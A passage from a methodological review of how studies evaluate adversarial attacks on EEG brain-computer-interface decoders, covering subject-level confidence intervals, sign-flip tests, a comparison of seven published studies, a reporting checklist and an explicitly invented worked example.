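Trials from one person are more alike than trials from different people, so a thousand trials from ten people carry less information about a new user than a thousand trials from a thousand people.

Bindra's results for EEGNet cover nine people with 288 test trials each, or 2,592 trials in total. If those trials were independent, the mean clean accuracy of 59.4% would have a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. But the nine accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is 16.7/√9, or 5.6 points. With so few people, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors on each side, or ±12.9 points. The narrow interval applies only to the mean accuracy for these nine people, while the wide one applies to people in general. The 2,592 trials estimate accuracy for people in general about as precisely as one trial from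 each of 78 people would.

Comparing each person with themselves removes much of this spread. At a budget of 0.25, the loss under attack had a mean of 25.7 points and a standard deviation of only 5.8, which gives an interval of ±4.5 points using the t distribution. Bindra reports an interval about a fifth narrower, from 22.4 to 29.6, using a percentile bootstrap. This method redraws the nine people at random many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting means. With so few people, it tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

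A mean can also hide how differently an attack affects individuals. Zhang and Wu list individual results for their decoder that works on spectrograms. One person's accuracy fell 72 points, from 86.2% to 13.8%, and another's fell 30, from 52.6% to 22.4%. Jia and colleagues publish clean accuracy for every person but accuracy under attack only as an average. One of the 14 people in their two-class dataset had a clean accuracy of 50.4% with ordinary training, 50.1% with adversarial training and 47.5% with the full SAFE method. All three are close to chance, so this person's attack results are uninformative, yet they count for a fourteenth of the average.

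### The uncertainty of a success rate

For one person, the number of initially correct trials limits the precision of the attack success rate. If the attack overturns a share p of n such trials, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

A decoder with 59% accuracy on a session of 288 trials classifies about 170 of them correctly. An attack success rate of 50% measured on those 170 trials has an uncertainty of ±7.5 points. A 10% test split of one person's 576 trials contains about 58. If the decoder classifies half of them correctly, the success rate is measured on 29 trials, and the uncertainty grows to ±18 points. The within-subject motor imagery test in *SW-ProxyCE* is close to this size, since its percentages are mostly consistent with 56 test trials per person. Its averages over nine people are more precise, but a ranking of the nine individuals would be mostly noise.

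The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack overturns all 29 trials, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which is far too precise for so small a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, has a lower limit of n/(n + 3.84) when all n trials are overturned, or 88% for 29 trials.

Balanced accuracy is less precise than raw accuracy when one class is rare. Each person in the P300 dataset has about 3,300 trials, of which 557 are targets, so a 20% test split contains about 111 targets and 549 other trials. At the accuracies EEGNet reached in the 2019 test, the uncertainty per person is ±3.0 points for raw accuracy and ±4.3 for balanced accuracy, because the 111 targets determine half of the balanced score.

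All these intervals treat the trials as independent draws from one person. Consecutive windows from the same film or seizure are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. A tester can account for this by resampling whole films or seizures instead of windows.

### What seeds add

Training the same network twice gives two different decoders, since the initial weights and the order of the trials are random. Chen and colleagues averaged three repeats and Jia and colleagues averaged five. Repeating the training shows whether a result depends on a lucky run, but it doesn't add people to the sample. Suppose the standard deviation is 16.7 points between people and 3 points between training runs. With nine people, the standard error of the mean is 5.7 points with one run per person and 5.6 with a hundred. Treating five runs for each of nine people as 45 independent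 results would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

A seed can also control different things. The ten seeds in *SW-ProxyCE* changed only which labelled trials the attacker held. For the linear probe on LaBraM, the loss averaged 23.2 points across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Across all six motor imagery decoders in this test, the loss averaged 18.7 points, compared with 20.1 in the paper's main single-seed results. The study did not retrain the decoders, so the effect of training remains unknown.

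The tester scores each trial by its worst outcome across attack restarts. For repeated training runs, the tester should average the results or show their range, because a user gets only one decoder, which may not be the worst one.

### The paired sign-flip test

A sign-flip test checks whether a difference between two conditions could be due to chance. Each person i has a difference dᵢ, such as accuracy with a defence minus accuracy without it. If the defence had no effect, dᵢ would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore recalculates the mean difference for every combination of plus and minus signs. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

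Nine people allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. In the two most extreme, all nine differences are positive or all nine are negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or 0.0039. With five people it is 0.0625, so no effect, however large, can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With three it is 0.25. Bindra ran a separate privacy test with only three seeds and therefore treats its results as descriptive.

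The limit on the smallest possible p-value matters more when a study makes many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so with nine people and 13 comparisons, even the smallest possible p-value becomes 0.051. Bindra uses the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

When an effect is obvious, the size of the loss and its interval are more informative than the p-value. Bindra reports a one-sided p-value of 0.002 for each of three decoders at a budget of 0.25, although their accuracy losses range from 24 to 33 points. All nine people lost accuracy with each decoder, which gives the lowest p-value the test can produce for nine people.

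The test is more useful for comparing defences. Jia and colleagues publish each person's clean accuracy, which allows two such tests. On six-class motor imagery, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy for all ten people, by 9.6 points on average, so p is 2/1,024, or 0.002. On the four-class dataset, the full SAFE method raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points on average compared with ordinary training on pooled data. But one person's rise from 42.4% to 63.0% accounts for 87% of the net gain. The other eight gained 0.4 points on average, and three of them lost accuracy. Here p is 0.37, so the data are compatible with no general improvement on this dataset.

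For cross-subject results, the p-values are approximate because the test assumes independent differences, and the nine differences are not fully independent. With nine people, the decoders for any two of them share seven of their eight training subjects.

### Published practice

The table compares seven studies. "n.s." means that the study does not state the item in its main text.

| Study | Norm | Unit | Budget | Point of injection | Attack settings | Attacker's knowledge | Split | Metric and denominator | Noise control | Code |
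|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu, 2019 | Maximum | Normalised amplitude | 0.1; 0.05 for motor imagery | After preprocessing | One step, predicted labels | White-, grey- and black-box | Shuffled 80/20; across subjects | Raw and balanced accuracy, all trials | Random signs, same size | n.s. |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Maximum | Signal's standard deviation | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | After alignment | FGSM; PGD, 20 steps of ε/10; AutoAttack | White-box | Across sessions or blocks | Balanced accuracy, all trials | n.s. | Link |
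| Yi and colleagues, 2024 | None; Euclidean distance measured afterwards | n.s. | None | After filtering | Adam, learning rate 0.02; steps n.s. | White- and grey-box | n.s. | Success rate, "total samples" | n.s. | n.s. |
| Jia and colleagues, 2026 | Maximum | Signal's standard deviation | 0.01 to 0.05; black-box to 0.1 | Decoder input | FGSM; PGD, steps n.s.; AutoAttack; two black-box attacks | White- and black-box | Across subjects | Balanced accuracy, all trials | n.s. | Promised |
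| Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026 | Maximum | Image scaled to 0–1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5; one result n.s. | Spectrogram image | FGSM | White-box | 90/10 within subject, also described as ten-fold | Accuracy, all trials | n.s. | n.s. |
| Bindra, 2026 | n.s. | Standardised per trial | 0.05 to 1 | After standardisation | PGD, 40 steps, 2 restarts; step size n.s. | White-box | Across sessions | Accuracy lost, all trials | Several kinds, on a separate scale | n.s. |
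| *SW-ProxyCE*, 2026 | Maximum | Standardised per channel and trial | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | After standardisation | One step, true labels | Public encoder and 20 labelled trials per class | Within and across subjects | Balanced accuracy, all trials; success rate, initially correct trials | Gaussian | Promised |

No two rows match in every column. Six of the seven studies use BCI Competition IV 2a, and five include a budget of 0.05, but their results are not directly comparable. At that budget, an undefended EEGNet's accuracy on this dataset ranges from 1.1% to 53.7%, probably because the studies used different norms.

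Naming the dataset does not fully specify the data a study used. These studies filter the motor imagery trials to 4–40, 8–32, 8–30 or 0–38 Hz. Chen and colleagues list a sampling rate of 256 Hz but 1,000 samples for a four-second trial, which implies 250 Hz. Such an error is harmless when the code is public, as theirs is, because readers can look up the rate used.

The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues are the most closely matched. Both align the data, attack EEGNet on this dataset and use the same norm, unit and white-box budgets. But one study tests on a different day from a person seen in training, while the other tests on a new person, and only the first reports the number of PGD steps. A difference between their accuracies under attack could therefore come from the split, the attack or the training method.

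A paper's stated definition of a metric can also be unreliable. Yi and colleagues define the success rate as the share of "total samples" and tested 500 samples per dataset, but their percentages on the EEGMMI dataset don't fit a denominator of 500. For ShallowCNN they fit 410, which was probably the number of samples classified correctly before the attack. The reported success rate of 96.3% would then be 395 of 410, or 79.0% if divided by all 500 samples.

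### A minimum report

These gaps suggest the following list. Most of the items take a line each, and a tester already has the information.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| People, sessions and trials in each set; whether trials were shuffled; what data the alignment and normalisation used | The split alone changed ShallowCNN's loss from 58 to 21 points |
| Filter band, sampling rate, reference and network version | Decoders trained on different bands may fail under different perturbations |
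| Norm, unit and budget, with the standard deviation in microvolts used for scaling | Without the norm, the perturbation behind a given ε can differ by a factor of thousands in power |
| The processing stage at which the perturbation enters | Later steps can remove a perturbation or amplify it |
| What the attacker has: gradients, labels, reference trials, number of queries, and the complete trial or only its beginning | True labels can drive accuracy to zero, while predicted labels turn some mistakes into correct answers |
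| Number and size of steps, restarts, loss, and the checks on the attack's strength | High attacked accuracy may come from a weak attack |
| Random noise of the same size on the same trials | It separates adversarial weakness from ordinary sensitivity to noise |
| At least three budgets, including one at which accuracy is still well above its floor | Decoders that all score about 1% can't be ranked |
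| For each person, class and budget, the number of trials that were right or wrong before and after | Readers can then calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy and success rate with any denominator |
| Intervals over people, and what each random seed changed | Intervals over trials say little about the next user |
| Code, trained weights and the predicted label of every trial | Another group can rerun the attack or try a stronger one |

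A study should release its predicted labels even when it can't share its EEG recordings for privacy reasons. A file with each trial's true label, clean prediction and attacked prediction contains no EEG, but it lets readers check the results computed from those labels.

### A specimen

The decoder, people and results in this example are invented. The first table describes the test.

| Item | Entry |
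|---|---|
| Data | 10 people imagining left-hand or right-hand movement; 200 training trials each on day 1, 100 test trials each on day 2, 50 per class |
| Processing | 22 channels, 250 Hz, 8–30 Hz, average reference, no alignment; each channel divided by its standard deviation on day 1 |
| Decoder | One EEGNet per person, one training run; four further runs moved mean attacked accuracy at ε = 0.03 by at most 1.6 points |
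| Budget | Maximum norm of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 standard deviations; with a median divisor of 9 µV, this is 0.09, 0.27 and 0.9 µV |
| Point of injection | After filtering, re-referencing and scaling |
| Attacker | White-box, with the complete trial and its true label |
| Attack | PGD on cross-entropy loss, 50 steps of ε/10, 5 restarts, worst result for each trial; 100 steps changed 2 of 1,000 decisions at ε = 0.03 |
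| Noise control | +ε or −ε at random in every entry |
| Intervals | 95%, over 10 people, from the t distribution |
| Files | Code, weights and all predicted labels |

The second table gives the results, with accuracies and success rates averaged over people. Raw and balanced accuracy are equal because the classes are the same size.

| Result | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.0% ± 7.8 | 75.0% ± 7.8 | 75.0% ± 7.8 |
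| Accuracy with noise | 74.9% ± 7.8 | 74.7% ± 7.9 | 73.5% ± 8.0 |
| Attacked accuracy | 60.2% ± 9.1 | 31.0% ± 9.5 | 2.2% ± 1.5 |
| Attack success rate, initially correct trials | 20.4% ± 3.9 | 60.2% ± 8.6 | 97.4% ± 1.6 |
| Attack: right to wrong | 148 of 750 | 440 of 750 | 728 of 750 |
| Attack: wrong to right | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Noise: right to wrong | 4 of 750 | 14 of 750 | 52 of 750 |
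| Noise: wrong to right | 3 of 250 | 11 of 250 | 37 of 250 |

The third table shows how many of each person's 100 test trials the decoder got right at the middle budget.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91 | 84 | 58 | 77 | 69 | 88 | 63 | 72 | 80 | 68 |
| Attacked | 52 | 41 | 12 | 33 | 24 | 47 | 15 | 27 | 36 | 23 |

At ε = 0.03, the success rate is 58.7% over all trials combined (440 of 750), while the mean of the ten individual rates is 60.2%. The two differ because the mean weights every person equally, however many trials the decoder got right for them. Treating the 750 trials as independent would give an interval of ±3.5 points, less than half the ±8.6 points calculated across people.

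The individual results also show that the attack lowered accuracy by a similar amount for everyone, although accuracy under attack ranged from 12% to 52%. Each person lost between 39 and 48 percentage points, and the mean loss was 44.0 ± 1.8 points. The sign-flip test gives p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with ten people.

Person 3 has the second highest count of lost trials and the highest attack success rate, 79%. But the decoder was right on only 58 of this person's 100 clean trials, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 15. The high success rate may therefore come from a decoder that never worked for person 3.
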